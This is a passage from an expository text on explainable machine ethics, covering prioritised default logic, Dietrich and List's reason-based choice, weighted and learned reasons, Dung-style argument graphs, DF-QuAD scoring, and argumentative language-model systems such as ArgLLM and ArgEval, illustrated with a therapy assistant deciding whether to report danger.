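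Knoks and Slavkovik object to ranked rewards because the relative importance of two considerations depends on the situation, and the same objection applies to a fixed order. Horty addresses this by making priorities part of the reasoning. Statements such as "Wish is weaker than Harm" can appear among the facts or as the conclusions of default rules. Each scenario then yields its own order and is proper if it passes the usual test using that order. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls this a variable priority theory, in contrast to a fixed one.

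Suppose the clinic's policy ranks preventing harm above the patient's wishes, a professional code does the reverse, and a further rule gives the policy priority over the code. The only proper scenario uses the clinic's ranking, and the assistant reports. The designers could also make the ranking depend on the patient, for example by letting Harm outrank Wish only if he has tried to hurt himself before. An explanation can then include the reason for the priority. Some ranking must eventually be taken as given, without a further reason, but the patient can at least see which one it is.

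Letting priorities vary makes the theory harder to run and to check. *Borhan* (2023), a working system for prioritised default logic, uses fixed priorities partly because varying ones would make the framework more complex. The paper adds that people can assign the priorities in advance in most industrial settings. This is plausible for a factory but much less so for a therapist.

In a default theory, a fact can lose its force when something undercuts it, even though the rule that normally gives it force is general. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that morality does not rest on general principles, because a fact that favours an action in one situation may fail to favour it in another. His conclusion does not follow, since general default rules allow the same variation. Thomason describes Horty's position as more moderate than Dancy's.

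An order among rules also ignores how much is at stake. If Harm outranks Privacy, then a patient's plan to run a marathon on a sore knee is a sufficient reason for the assistant to disclose his medical details. The designers can restrict the rule to serious harm, or write several harm rules with different priorities, but every refinement lengthens the list that people have to check. The order also doesn't help when a single rule supports two incompatible actions. Suppose a patient asked last month that his sister be told if he was ever in danger, but asks tonight that nobody be told. Both are explicit wishes, and Jahn and colleagues don't rank different applications of the same rule, so the assistant may follow either wish until somebody adds that later wishes outrank earlier ones.

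No refinement of the order can account for reasons that add up. The patient's wish, his privacy and the risk that he will never trust a therapist again might together outweigh a small chance of harm, even if none of them would alone. Horty's definition compares each rule with stronger conflicting rules one at a time, so a reason that outweighs each of several others individually also outweighs them combined.

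## Weighing reasons that add up

Suppose the therapy assistant's patient mentions a plan that carries a small risk of injury. He asks the assistant not to tell anyone, and a report would disclose where he is. The risk counts 3 in favour of reporting, while his request and his privacy each count 2 against it. The risk outweighs either reason alone, but together they outweigh the risk 4 to 3, so the assistant should not report.

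Horty's default rules compare these reasons one at a time, so Harm would defeat both Wish and Privacy, and the program would wrongly report. To prevent this, the designers must add a rule from "he objects and his location is private" to "do not report" and rank it above Harm. Every group of reasons that could prevail together needs its own rule, and ten reasons on the same side form 1,013 groups of two or more. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) therefore see no natural way for Horty's priority order to represent how weights combine.

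Adding up the numbers is simpler, but it can also give the wrong answer. If the patient objects only because he wants to keep his location private, then his wish and his privacy are one concern, and adding them counts it twice. The case against reporting is then worth about 2, and the assistant should report. A theory of *accrual*, the logicians' term for how reasons combine, has to allow for both separate and overlapping reasons.

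### Ranking bundles of reasons

Economists usually take an agent's preferences between fully described outcomes as given and study how the agent can best satisfy them. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) try to explain the preferences themselves. In their model, a reason is a proposition that is true of some options and false of others. At any time, some set *M* of these propositions motivates the agent, and she sees each option *x* as the bundle *M*(*x*) of propositions in *M* that are true of *x*. A *weighing relation* ranks the bundles, and the agent prefers *x* to *y* if *M*(*x*) ranks above *M*(*y*).

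The therapy assistant's designers would rank the bundle {harm prevented} above {wish respected} and above {location private}. They can separately decide whether to rank it above the combined bundle {wish respected, location private}.

Dietrich and List give an example with two possible reasons: *A*, that health care is available to everyone, and *C*, that it is cheap for the agent. She ranks the bundles {*A*, *C*} > {*A*} > {*C*} > ∅, where ∅ is the empty bundle. The table shows her preference between a universal scheme that would cost her a lot and a restricted scheme that would be cheap for her.

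| What motivates her | Universal scheme | Cheap scheme | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *C* | {*A*} | {*C*} | Universal |
| *A* only | {*A*} | ∅ | Universal |
| *C* only | ∅ | {*C*} | Cheap |
| Neither | ∅ | ∅ | Indifferent |

The ranking of bundles is the same in every row. She can switch from the cheap scheme to the universal one without learning anything new about either, simply because other people's access has begun to matter to her. Dietrich and List describe a politician who prefers invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy when cheap oil is his only motivation. He may change his mind when he also starts to care whether a policy leads to war.

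### When one ranking is enough

Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can account for an agent's preferences in every state of motivation if and only if those preferences satisfy two axioms.

- **Axiom 1:** if *M*(*x*) = *M*(*y*), the agent is indifferent between *x* and *y*.
- **Axiom 2:** if additional reasons start to motivate the agent, but none of them is true of *x* or *y*, her preference between *x* and *y* stays the same.

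The theorem assumes that her preferences in each state are complete and transitive. It also assumes that if *M* and *M*′ are possible sets of motivating reasons, then so is *M* ∩ *M*′, the set of reasons they share.

One direction of the proof is easy. If her preferences come from a single weighing relation, two options with the same bundle must tie, and a new reason that is true of neither option leaves both bundles unchanged.

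For the other direction, we can try to read the weighing relation off her preferences. Bundle *S* ranks at least as high as bundle *T* if she likes some option with bundle *S* at least as much as some option with bundle *T*. This would fail if another pair of options had the same two bundles in a different state of motivation, and she had the opposite preference between them. The axioms rule that out:

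1. Suppose *x* and *y* have bundles *S* and *T* when *M* motivates her, and *x*′ and *y*′ have bundles *S* and *T* when *M*′ does.
2. Every reason in *S* or *T* belongs to both *M* and *M*′. Any reason in *M* but not in *M*′ is therefore true of neither *x* nor *y*. By Axiom 2, her preference between *x* and *y* would be the same if only *M* ∩ *M*′ motivated her.
3. By the same argument, so would her preference between *x*′ and *y*′.
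4. In that shared state, *x* and *x*′ both have bundle *S*, and *y* and *y*′ both have bundle *T*. By Axiom 1 she is indifferent within each pair. Since her preferences are transitive, she must rank *x* against *y* as she ranks *x*′ against *y*′.

Axiom 2 is the more doubtful of the two. Dietrich and List consider a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, yet when he starts to care whether a dinner includes Bordeaux, he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. They reply that a second reason, the sophistication of the food, must also have begun to motivate him. This is plausible, but if we may always add an unmentioned reason when a preference changes unexpectedly, no observation can count against the axiom.

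The theorem also allows rankings of property sets that form a cycle. For example, a market might offer three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a Hybrid that is big and green. An agent could rank {fast} above {big}, {big} above {green}, and {green} above {fast}, yet have a consistent order of the three cars in each state of motivation. But if only the properties that distinguish two cars motivate her when she compares them, she chooses the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle.

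Dietrich and List's second theorem rules out such cycles in the ranking if, for every possible combination of reasons, there is an option with exactly those reasons. If the market also included a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, an agent motivated by all three properties would have to rank them consistently.

### What choices reveal about reasons

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) presents a model in which the situation determines which properties motivate the agent. In one example, William is at a dinner party where the fruit basket holds two small apples and a big banana. He likes big fruit, but he thinks it rude to take the last of a kind, so he takes an apple. When the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him lose his inhibitions and he takes the banana. No fixed ranking of the fruits explains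 this, since he could have had the banana or an apple both times. Dietrich and List explain his choices by saying that politeness motivates him only when there is no chocolate.

A different explanation fits all of his choices equally well, so we can't tell from them which is true. Perhaps he always considers both politeness and the presence of chocolate, but his ranking of bundles gives politeness no importance when there is chocolate. The chocolate would then undercut politeness. He would have remembered his manners but disregarded them, rather than forgotten them as in the first explanation.

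Choices can show that a list of properties is incomplete. If someone regularly chooses one option over another that shares every property on the list, something else must be influencing her. Dietrich and List also restrict the explanations a theorist may give by allowing the motivating properties to differ between two situations only if the situations differ in some listed property.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related difficulty in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Schwarz points out that a model on which you care only about the colour of the cup would predict the same preference. The eye-colour donor raises the same problem. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would distinguish these two hypotheses, but no such test would distinguish the two explanations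 of William.

Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define the selected properties as those that are reasons for the agent's preferences, but then the model can't also explain what a reason is. This matters for anyone trying to work out the reasons of a person or an opaque policy, but much less for a program that computes its decisions from a list of properties, because nobody has to infer the list from its choices.

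More generally, Schwarz calls the model "a rebranded version" of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in decision analysis that evaluates an option by a list of its attributes. The new element is that the relevant attributes can change with the situation. This seems right, but it is hardly an objection, and Schwarz likes the older theory. Allowing this change also helps with explanation, because it distinguishes someone who has started to care about war from someone who always cared about it and now gives it more weight.

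Schwarz also argues that the model leaves out many ordinary reasons because it covers only the things you value. For example, rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella. But it rains whether or not you carry one, and what you value is staying dry. Rain is a reason because it indicates that an umbrella will help you stay dry.

A program's explanation needs both kinds of reason. The patient can learn the value at stake from "You were likely to be hurt", but he also needs to know which of his messages the assistant took as a sign of danger, since it may have made its mistake there. The designers could use default rules to infer from the signs which values are at stake, and a weighing relation to compare those values.

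### Fixed numbers and changing weights

The simplest weighing relation gives each reason *R* a number *w*(*R*), positive if it counts in favour and negative if it counts against. The agent prefers the option whose motivating reasons have the larger sum. In the health care example, weights of 2 for *A* and 1 for *C* produce the right ranking. Using numbers also prevents the cycle in the car example. It takes much less work to specify the weights too, because ten reasons need only ten numbers, whereas a general weighing relation may have to rank 1,024 bundles.

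Weights of 3 and 1 would also work in the health care example. To choose between these and the weights of 2 and 1, we need to look at gambles, which Dietrich and List rank by expected weight. Suppose the agent can have either the cheap scheme for certain or a coin toss between the universal scheme and one that is neither universal nor cheap. She is indifferent if the weights are 2 and 1, since half of 2 is 1, but prefers the coin toss if they are 3 and 1.

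Under simple addition, a reason contributes the same amount whatever else is true. Many philosophers deny that reasons work this way. A patient's wish to be alone normally counts against interfering, but if he is in a crisis it may count for less, or even be a reason to check on him. Simple addition can't represent this change. The crisis is a fact about the situation, so it is true of every option, and any weight it has is added to all of them and cancels out. Dietrich and List's general model can represent the change, because adding the same fact to two bundles can change how they rank.

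Alcaraz and colleagues also give each reason a numerical weight, but treat it as a default that other facts can change. An *amplifier* increases the weight, an *attenuator* reduces it, and an undercutter sets it to zero. These facts have their own weights, which further facts can modify.

In one example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is next to you. The promise counts 2 for eating the cake, and so does your pleasure in eating it. Your niece's hunger counts 3 for giving it to her and her pleasure counts 2, but she stole a toy today, which counts 3 against rewarding her. The total is 4 for eating the cake and 2 for giving it to her, so eating it has more support.

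Then your mother releases you from the promise, and you remember that your niece sincerely regrets the theft. The release undercuts the promise, and the regret, with a weight of 2, reduces the importance of the theft from 3 to 1. Now the reasons for giving your niece the cake outweigh the reasons against it by 4 to 2.

Alcaraz and colleagues offer four formulas for modifying a weight. One adds and subtracts the weights of the modifiers. Another multiplies the original weight by 1 plus the weight of each amplifier and divides it by 1 plus the weight of each attenuator. All four happen to give the theft a weight of 1 here.

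Modifiers can also correct the double counting in the therapy example. If the patient objects only to protect his privacy, the designers can let that fact attenuate the weight of his wish, so that the two reasons have a combined weight of 2. Modifiers can't make a reason support the opposite action, though, because its weight never falls below zero. If a wish to be alone is sometimes a reason to intervene, the designers must undercut the original reason in those cases and write a new one for intervening.

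This is a good reply to the complaint that weights are unstable, as long as the designers list the modifiers in advance. If they add a new one whenever a verdict looks wrong, the weights explain nothing. In a doctoral thesis, Streit, one of the three researchers, also uses a system of context-dependent weights to answer philosophical objections to weighing.

### Learning the weights from cases

The model still needs default weights, which Alcaraz and colleagues estimate from decided cases with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many training cases it decides correctly. It keeps the better sets, combines parts of them into new ones, and changes some weights at random. It repeats this process for up to 100 rounds.

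To test this, the researchers generated random networks of reasons and modifiers, gave each reason and modifier a weight between 0 and 5, and used the weights to decide 500 cases with five options each. The algorithm received the structure of each network, meaning which facts bear on which options and how, but not the weights. It trained on 200 cases, and they tested its estimates on the other 300.

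| Condition | Correct verdicts on new cases |
|---|---|
| 50 considerations | 90–96% |
| 100 considerations | Over 80% |
| 50 considerations, with a 40% chance of replacing each training answer at random | 91–95% |
| No training, every weight set to 2.5 | 62–73% |

The last row shows how much the structure contributes to accuracy. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but comparing the trained and untrained results for each formula suggests only 22 to 28. Either way, the people who decide which facts are reasons, and for what, influence the verdicts more than the learning algorithm. The researchers suggest that domain experts could supply this structure. They have not tried the method on real cases, where experts might disagree about the structure, and they say the method is not ready for use.

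The tests also measure only whether the verdicts are right, not whether the estimated weights are close to the original ones. The algorithm was about as accurate when its formula differed from the one used to generate the cases as when the two matched. Different accounts of how the reasons interact can therefore produce nearly the same verdicts, which is reassuring for prediction but worrying for explanation. An explanation that cites a learned weight is still faithful, because the program did use that number, but the number is weak evidence of how much the reason mattered to the people who decided the training cases.

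### Adding moral reasons to usefulness

A robot also has a job to do, and it rarely knows all the facts. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a hospital robot that answers patients' calls and must sometimes recharge its battery. A patient might want a glass of water or need resuscitation. Patients can't specify which when they call, because they could exaggerate to get served first, so the robot has to rely on probabilities.

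For each thing the patient might want, the robot finds the moral principles that would apply and the actions they would permit. Each principle gives a reason for those actions, with a strength equal to the probability that the patient wants that thing multiplied by the importance of the principle. For each action, the robot adds the strengths of the reasons to the expected utility for the robot's ordinary goals, then picks the action with the highest total. It stores the calculation so that it can explain the decision later.

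Suppose that saving a life has an importance of 100, and that recharging before a minor errand has an importance of 10 when the battery is low. If there is a 5% chance that the patient needs resuscitation, the reason to answer the call has a strength of 5 and the reason to recharge has a strength of 9.5. Unless answering is much more useful, the robot recharges instead, even though the patient may be dying. Raising the importance of saving a life only lowers the probability below which this happens.

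Baum and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee a rescue attempt whenever there is any hope. Giving rescue an infinite weight would guarantee it, but then the slightest chance of an emergency would override everything else, and two infinite weights could leave the robot with no acceptable action.

They considered a stricter design that first removes every morally impermissible action and then picks the most useful of the rest. They rejected it for uncertain cases because a negligible difference in moral strength could rule out a far more useful action. They would still want moral limits to override usefulness in systems such as autonomous weapons. They also say their robot's behaviour is always justifiable because it acts on the best reasons it has, though for the patient in the example this depends entirely on whether the weights were right.

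Adding moral strength to usefulness also requires a common scale. In Baum and colleagues' illustration, an action with moral strength 18 and utility 3 beats one with 10 of each, by 21 to 20. But the units of utility are normally arbitrary. If we double every utility, the robot's ranking of actions by usefulness stays the same, but the second action wins by 30 to 24. Whoever sets the scale decides how much usefulness it takes to outweigh a moral wrong, so an explanation should disclose the scale.

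### What a number leaves unexplained

Dietrich and List distinguish two ways a decision can be unjustified. The agent may have considered the wrong reasons, like the politician who cares only about oil, or she may have weighed the right reasons badly. A record of a weighted decision lets people check for both. The patient can see that the assistant considered his wish and gave it a weight of 2, and that it gave the risk a weight of 3.

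But he can't see why the risk counts for more. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to treating rewards as reasons applies here too. A promise and an injury may both have a weight of 3 for quite different reasons, and he can't tell from the number what those reasons are.

Modifiers can partly explain why a reason has the weight it does. If the risk has a default weight of 2 and the patient's previous injury raises it to 3, the assistant can cite that injury, and the patient can reply that the injury was an accident. The designers still have to defend the default weights by moral argument, as they would a ranking of rules.

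That defence is harder when an algorithm has chosen the weights. The designers may be able to say only that a weight of 3 fitted the training cases, and 2.5 or 4 might have fitted them just as well. One remedy would be to keep many sets of weights that fit equally well and cite only the comparisons that have the same result in every set. If the risk outweighs the patient's wish in all of them, the assistant can tell him so. If the result varies for whether his wish and his privacy together outweigh the risk, the training cases have not settled the question, and a person should decide.

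## Setting reasons out as arguments and counterarguments

Suppose the therapy assistant's patient says his previous injury was an accident, and a clinician replies that it was his third such accident this year. A model with modifiers would represent this exchange as successive changes to a weight. An argument graph keeps each objection and reply as a separate item and can determine which ones to accept without using numbers.

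### Which arguments stand

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) sets out the standard theory. It uses a graph made up of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. The theory doesn't depend on what the arguments contain, so it applies equally to default rules, legal claims or sentences written by a language model.

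A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A program can find the arguments that stand as follows:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Add every argument that the accepted set defends.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

*F*(*S*) is the set of arguments that a set *S* defends. The program starts from the empty set and applies *F* repeatedly until the output stops changing. The final set is the *grounded extension*.

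Dung gives the example of two people whose countries are at war, arguing about who is blocking negotiations.

- ***i*₁:** My government can't negotiate with yours, because yours doesn't recognise mine.
- ***a*:** Yours doesn't recognise mine either.
- ***i*₂:** But yours is a terrorist government.

The arguments *i*₁ and *a* attack each other, since each blames the other side. *i*₂ also attacks *a*, because it would justify the refusal to recognise that government. The first round accepts *i*₂, which has no attackers. The second round adds *i*₁, which *i*₂ defends by attacking *a*. The third round adds nothing, so the first speaker wins because nobody answered *i*₂. If the second speaker denied the accusation and nobody challenged the denial, only the denial would be accepted, and *i*₁ and *a* would be deadlocked.

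The grounded extension is cautious. In the Nixon example, the arguments from his being a Quaker and a Republican attack each other, so the grounded extension includes neither. Dung therefore also defines a *preferred extension*, which is a maximal set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together defend every argument in the set. The Nixon example has two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion, just as it had two proper scenarios. This match is expected, because Dung shows that Reiter's default logic is a special case of argument graphs.

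To build a graph from ranked rules, the designer has to decide which conflicts count as successful attacks. In *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, Yu and Lu (2024) let an attack succeed unless the attacker ranks below its target. Their work is for designers of self-driving cars who must defend their choices legally.

In the therapy example, Wish and Harm are unranked, so they attack each other. Harm outranks Privacy, so Harm attacks Privacy but Privacy does not attack Harm. The preferred extensions are {Harm} and {Wish, Privacy}, because Wish defends Privacy by attacking Harm. An assistant that follows the patient's wish must therefore also protect his location, which Horty's definition of defeat did not require. But the graph also reinstates the full refund for the customer with the faulty sale item, so the shop would still need an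 undercutter.

Yu and Lu leave undercutters out. They object that undercutting attacks succeed regardless of priority, and they see no basis for this in law. In their system, a designer would instead write a higher-ranked norm with the opposite conclusion. But suppose you promised two friends you would come to dinner, and one releases you. A norm concluding that you need not go would also attack the argument from the other promise, unless that argument ranked higher. The release should remove only one argument, so it is better to let undercutters attack individual arguments.

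### Reading a dispute tree

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by the questions they answer: why the system reached an outcome, what would have happened with different information, and how to get a better outcome. A *dispute tree* can answer all three. It has the argument for the decision at the top, all the objections to it underneath, and one reply under each objection. Any objections to a reply go under that reply, and so on. The decision stands if replies can be chosen so that every branch ends in a reply with no objections to it.

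Suppose the therapy assistant decides to report the danger, and its tree looks like this:

- **Report the danger**, because the patient is likely to harm himself.
  - *Objection:* he asked the assistant not to intervene.
    - *Reply:* he is in an acute crisis, so his request has no force.
  - *Objection:* his message was a song lyric.
    - *Reply:* he named a park and is on his way there.

The program can answer "why did you report this?" by reading the tree from the top down and giving each objection with its reply. It can answer "what if this argument failed?" by deleting the argument and recomputing the grounded extension. In this example, the decision to report and the patient's request attack each other, while the other attacks go one way.

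| Argument that fails | Result |
|---|---|
| Objection: he asked the assistant not to intervene | Reporting still stands |
| Objection: the message was a song lyric | Reporting still stands |
| Reply: he is in an acute crisis | Reporting and the request are deadlocked |
| Reply: he named a park and is on his way there | Reporting no longer stands |

The patient has to attack the replies, because he gains nothing if an objection to reporting fails. The table shows that proving he never mentioned a park would overturn the decision, while proving he was calm would only produce a deadlock, which a person might then have to resolve.

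The tree can also mislead him, because it gives only one reply to each objection. The graph might contain another reply to the song-lyric objection, for example that he wrote a farewell note this morning. He could then refute the reply about the park and find that the decision hasn't changed. The program should recompute the whole graph after each challenge and show him any replies the tree left out.

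### Giving the arguments strengths

In a graph without numbers, one weak objection is enough to defeat a decision if nobody answers it. *DF-QuAD*, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", avoids this by giving arguments strengths. Rago, Toni and colleagues devised it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to help people with difficult decisions. Arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the program considers the others.

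An argument with no attackers or supporters has a strength equal to its base score. The program starts with these arguments and then works towards the claim, calculating the strength of each argument as follows.

1. Combine the strengths of its attackers. Two attackers with strengths *v*₁ and *v*₂ have a combined strength of *v*₁ + *v*₂ − *v*₁*v*₂. For any number of attackers, the formula is *v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ).
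2. Combine the supporters in the same way to get *v*ₛ. If there are none on one side, that side has a strength of 0.
3. If the support is stronger, raise the base score *v*₀ to *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ).
4. If the attack is stronger, lower it to *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ). If the two are equal, leave it unchanged.

Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that steps 3 and 4 both reduce to 0.5 + 0.5(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) when the base score is 0.5.

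For example, the claim that the patient is in danger might have a base score of 0.5. The fact that he named a place supports the claim with a strength of 0.8, and the fact that he has sent similar messages before and come to no harm attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

Suppose a second attacker, that he made plans for tomorrow, has a strength of 0.5. The combined attack is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals the support, so the claim returns to 0.5. The patient or his therapist can challenge several parts of the calculation.

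| What they challenge | Change to the graph | New strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point | Lower the claim's base score to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The supporter's score | Lower it from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The second attacker | Add an argument that attacks it with a strength of 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Whether the second attacker is really a separate point | Remove it | 0.6 |

In the third row, the new argument acts through two levels. It reduces the second attacker's strength from 0.5 to 0.2, which reduces the combined attack to 0.68. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.68) = 0.56.

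The last row shows the double-counting problem again. DF-QuAD treats the attackers as separate points, which is correct if they are separate. But if the program listed the first attacker twice in different words, the combined attack would be 0.84, and the claim would fall to 0.48.

A score of 1 causes a different problem. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1, and refuting all the other attackers doesn't change the result.

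### Letting a language model propose the arguments

Writing these graphs by hand takes experts a lot of time. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model writes the arguments and a separate program, the solver, works out the verdict.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first such systems, the argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, which judges whether claims are true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those. The system uses a second prompt to get the model's confidence in each argument, which becomes that argument's base score. DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of the claim, and the system classifies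 the claim as true if the result is above 0.5.

The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They compared ArgLLMs with three simpler methods: asking the model directly, asking how confident it is in the claim, and asking it to reason step by step before answering (*chain-of-thought*). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the eight models, using the ArgLLM version with one argument on each side.

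| Model and claims | Direct question | Confidence | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model sets the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought. This is true of the last column, where the language model scores the claim before the solver processes any arguments. When the claim starts at 0.5 and the result depends only on the arguments, accuracy in these four tests falls by 7 to 9 percentage points. Across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, the version in the last column scored within 4 points of simply asking the model for its confidence. Most of the accuracy seems to come from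 the model's initial score for the claim, which the graph doesn't explain.

In an example from the same paper, the model assessed the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. It gave the supporting argument a strength of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final strength was 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71. From a neutral start of 0.5, the same arguments would have raised it only to 0.575. A user who reads the two arguments would wrongly conclude that they mattered more than the claim's starting strength.

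#### Tests with a newer model

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested ArgLLMs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about debates, such as who won or whether a comment changed someone's mind. Asking the model directly gave 74.4% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for ArgLLMs with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two. The comparison puts ArgLLMs at a disadvantage because Han and colleagues gave every claim a starting score of 0.5, which had also done worse in the earlier tests.

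They did better with their own system, which generates arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate and scores each argument separately from its link to the claim. It reached 78.4% when a second model's prediction set the starting point, but that prediction alone was right 77.0% of the time. With a neutral start, the system got 74.8%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly. The neutral-start result is more encouraging for anyone who wants explanations, because the verdict then rests entirely on arguments and scores that a user can inspect.

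The solver also seems to improve accuracy, which was 78.4% with the solver and 75.1% when a language model decided from the same graph and scores. But where the second model was already at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

Other designs differ in where they get their arguments and how they weigh them. *ART* (2026) pits every supporting argument against every attacking one. MArgE, one of the systems that Vasileiou and colleagues survey, combines arguments from several language models to reduce the influence of anything a single model makes up. ArgRAG builds its graph from retrieved documents, but in tests by Han and colleagues, it was less accurate on all three fact-checking datasets than giving the documents directly to the language model.

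The designs also differ in how they classify a claim that ends at exactly 0.5, like the one about the patient. Freedman and colleagues would classify it as false, and Han and colleagues as true. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds a third verdict, "uncertain", which seems the most sensible here. Users should therefore be able to see and dispute the threshold too.

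#### Corrections that last

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which an ArgLLM wrongly rejects a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument. When a user lowers that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, the verdict changes to true. But the system builds a new graph for each claim, so it may make the same mistake next time.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with a system called ArgEval, which was applied to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines and builds one reusable graph of arguments for each of nine treatments. Every argument has a condition. For instance, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical brain structure or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of how well they can function. For a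 new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts, the program removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. If a doctor corrects an argument, the correction also applies to later patients who meet its condition. Dejl and colleagues report that correcting the system based on a single case substantially improved its results. A mistaken correction would also affect later patients, so a hospital would need to decide who may change the shared graphs.

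Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, using rules reviewed by an oncologist to determine the right recommendations. The best version matched 88.2% of them, compared with 86.3% for the same language model used directly. With a different language model, direct use did better, matching 87.8% compared with 84.9% for the best version of ArgEval. Results varied greatly with the settings, and the worst version matched only 44.3%. Giving every treatment a base score of 0.5 always worked better than letting the model set the score, the reverse of the result for ArgLLMs. The researchers suggest that a treatment with a high base score may still be wrong for a particular patient.

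### What the solver guarantees

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations from these graphs as faithful by construction, unlike chain-of-thought, which can omit what influenced the answer. This is true of the solver's step, because the graph, the scores, the formula and the threshold determine the verdict, and anyone can check the calculation.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under DF-QuAD, a correction that adds or strengthens an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and one that adds or strengthens an argument against it never raises it. A correction can still have no effect, for example when another attacker already has a strength of 1. They note that another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee. Even then, the verdict changes only if the claim's strength crosses the threshold.

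These guarantees don't cover how the language model builds the graph. The model may leave out the most important argument, especially in an ArgLLM, which allows only one attacker per argument. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the omission. Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument to link to the passage it came from, which would help people find unsupported arguments but not missing ones.

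ArgEval can prompt a language model with a checklist that its designers wrote with a medical expert. It covers whether the patient has any contraindications, whether the guidelines establish a net benefit, and whether a better alternative exists. With one model, the checklist raised the match rate from 69% to 80% for graphs with one layer of arguments, but lowered it from 85% to 70% for graphs with two. With the other model, it slightly lowered the rate for one-layer graphs and raised the rate for two-layer graphs. The checklist is still useful because it lets a doctor see which questions the model was supposed to address.

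Another problem is that the language model producing the scores is opaque. Suppose an ArgLLM scores the argument that a patient is too frail for surgery higher when the patient is a woman. The graph would show the score but not the influence of her sex. ArgEval is better protected against this because it sets the scores before the model receives any patient's details. A patient's sex could then affect the result only through a written condition or a mistake in extracting the facts of the case.

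The graph also doesn't show what the language model would have decided without it. In the Kepler example, the model answered "false" both when asked directly and after chain-of-thought, but the ArgLLM's verdict was "true". This difference doesn't undermine the explanation if the solver makes the decision. But if a company lets the language model decide and then generates a graph to explain the answer, the graph is only a post-hoc explanation and may support the opposite verdict.

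Some systems use the solver's result only as input to a language model, which gives the final answer. In a second system by Han and colleagues, more credible pieces of evidence attack less credible ones that contradict them, and the language model is told which pieces stand before it answers. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article attributed the tear to vomiting. The article's text had the higher credibility score and defeated the headline, and the model correctly answered "no", having answered "yes" without this information. On the dataset containing this question, telling the model which evidence stood raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.3%. But the model's answer doesn't have to follow the graph of evidence, so the graph may not show why the model answered as it did.

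## Learning reasons and their priorities from decided cases

No designer can write down every reason that a robot or a therapy assistant will need, or foresee every conflict between those reasons. According to the Vienna research funder WWTF, acquiring norms in a form that machines can use is a central open problem. In a project it presents, Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis want to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

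Common-law courts already do the second of these. Judges decide disputes one at a time and give reasons, which later judges have to respect, and a body of law builds up without anyone writing a complete legal code first. Horty has turned this practice into a formal model that a program can use.

### The reason model of precedent

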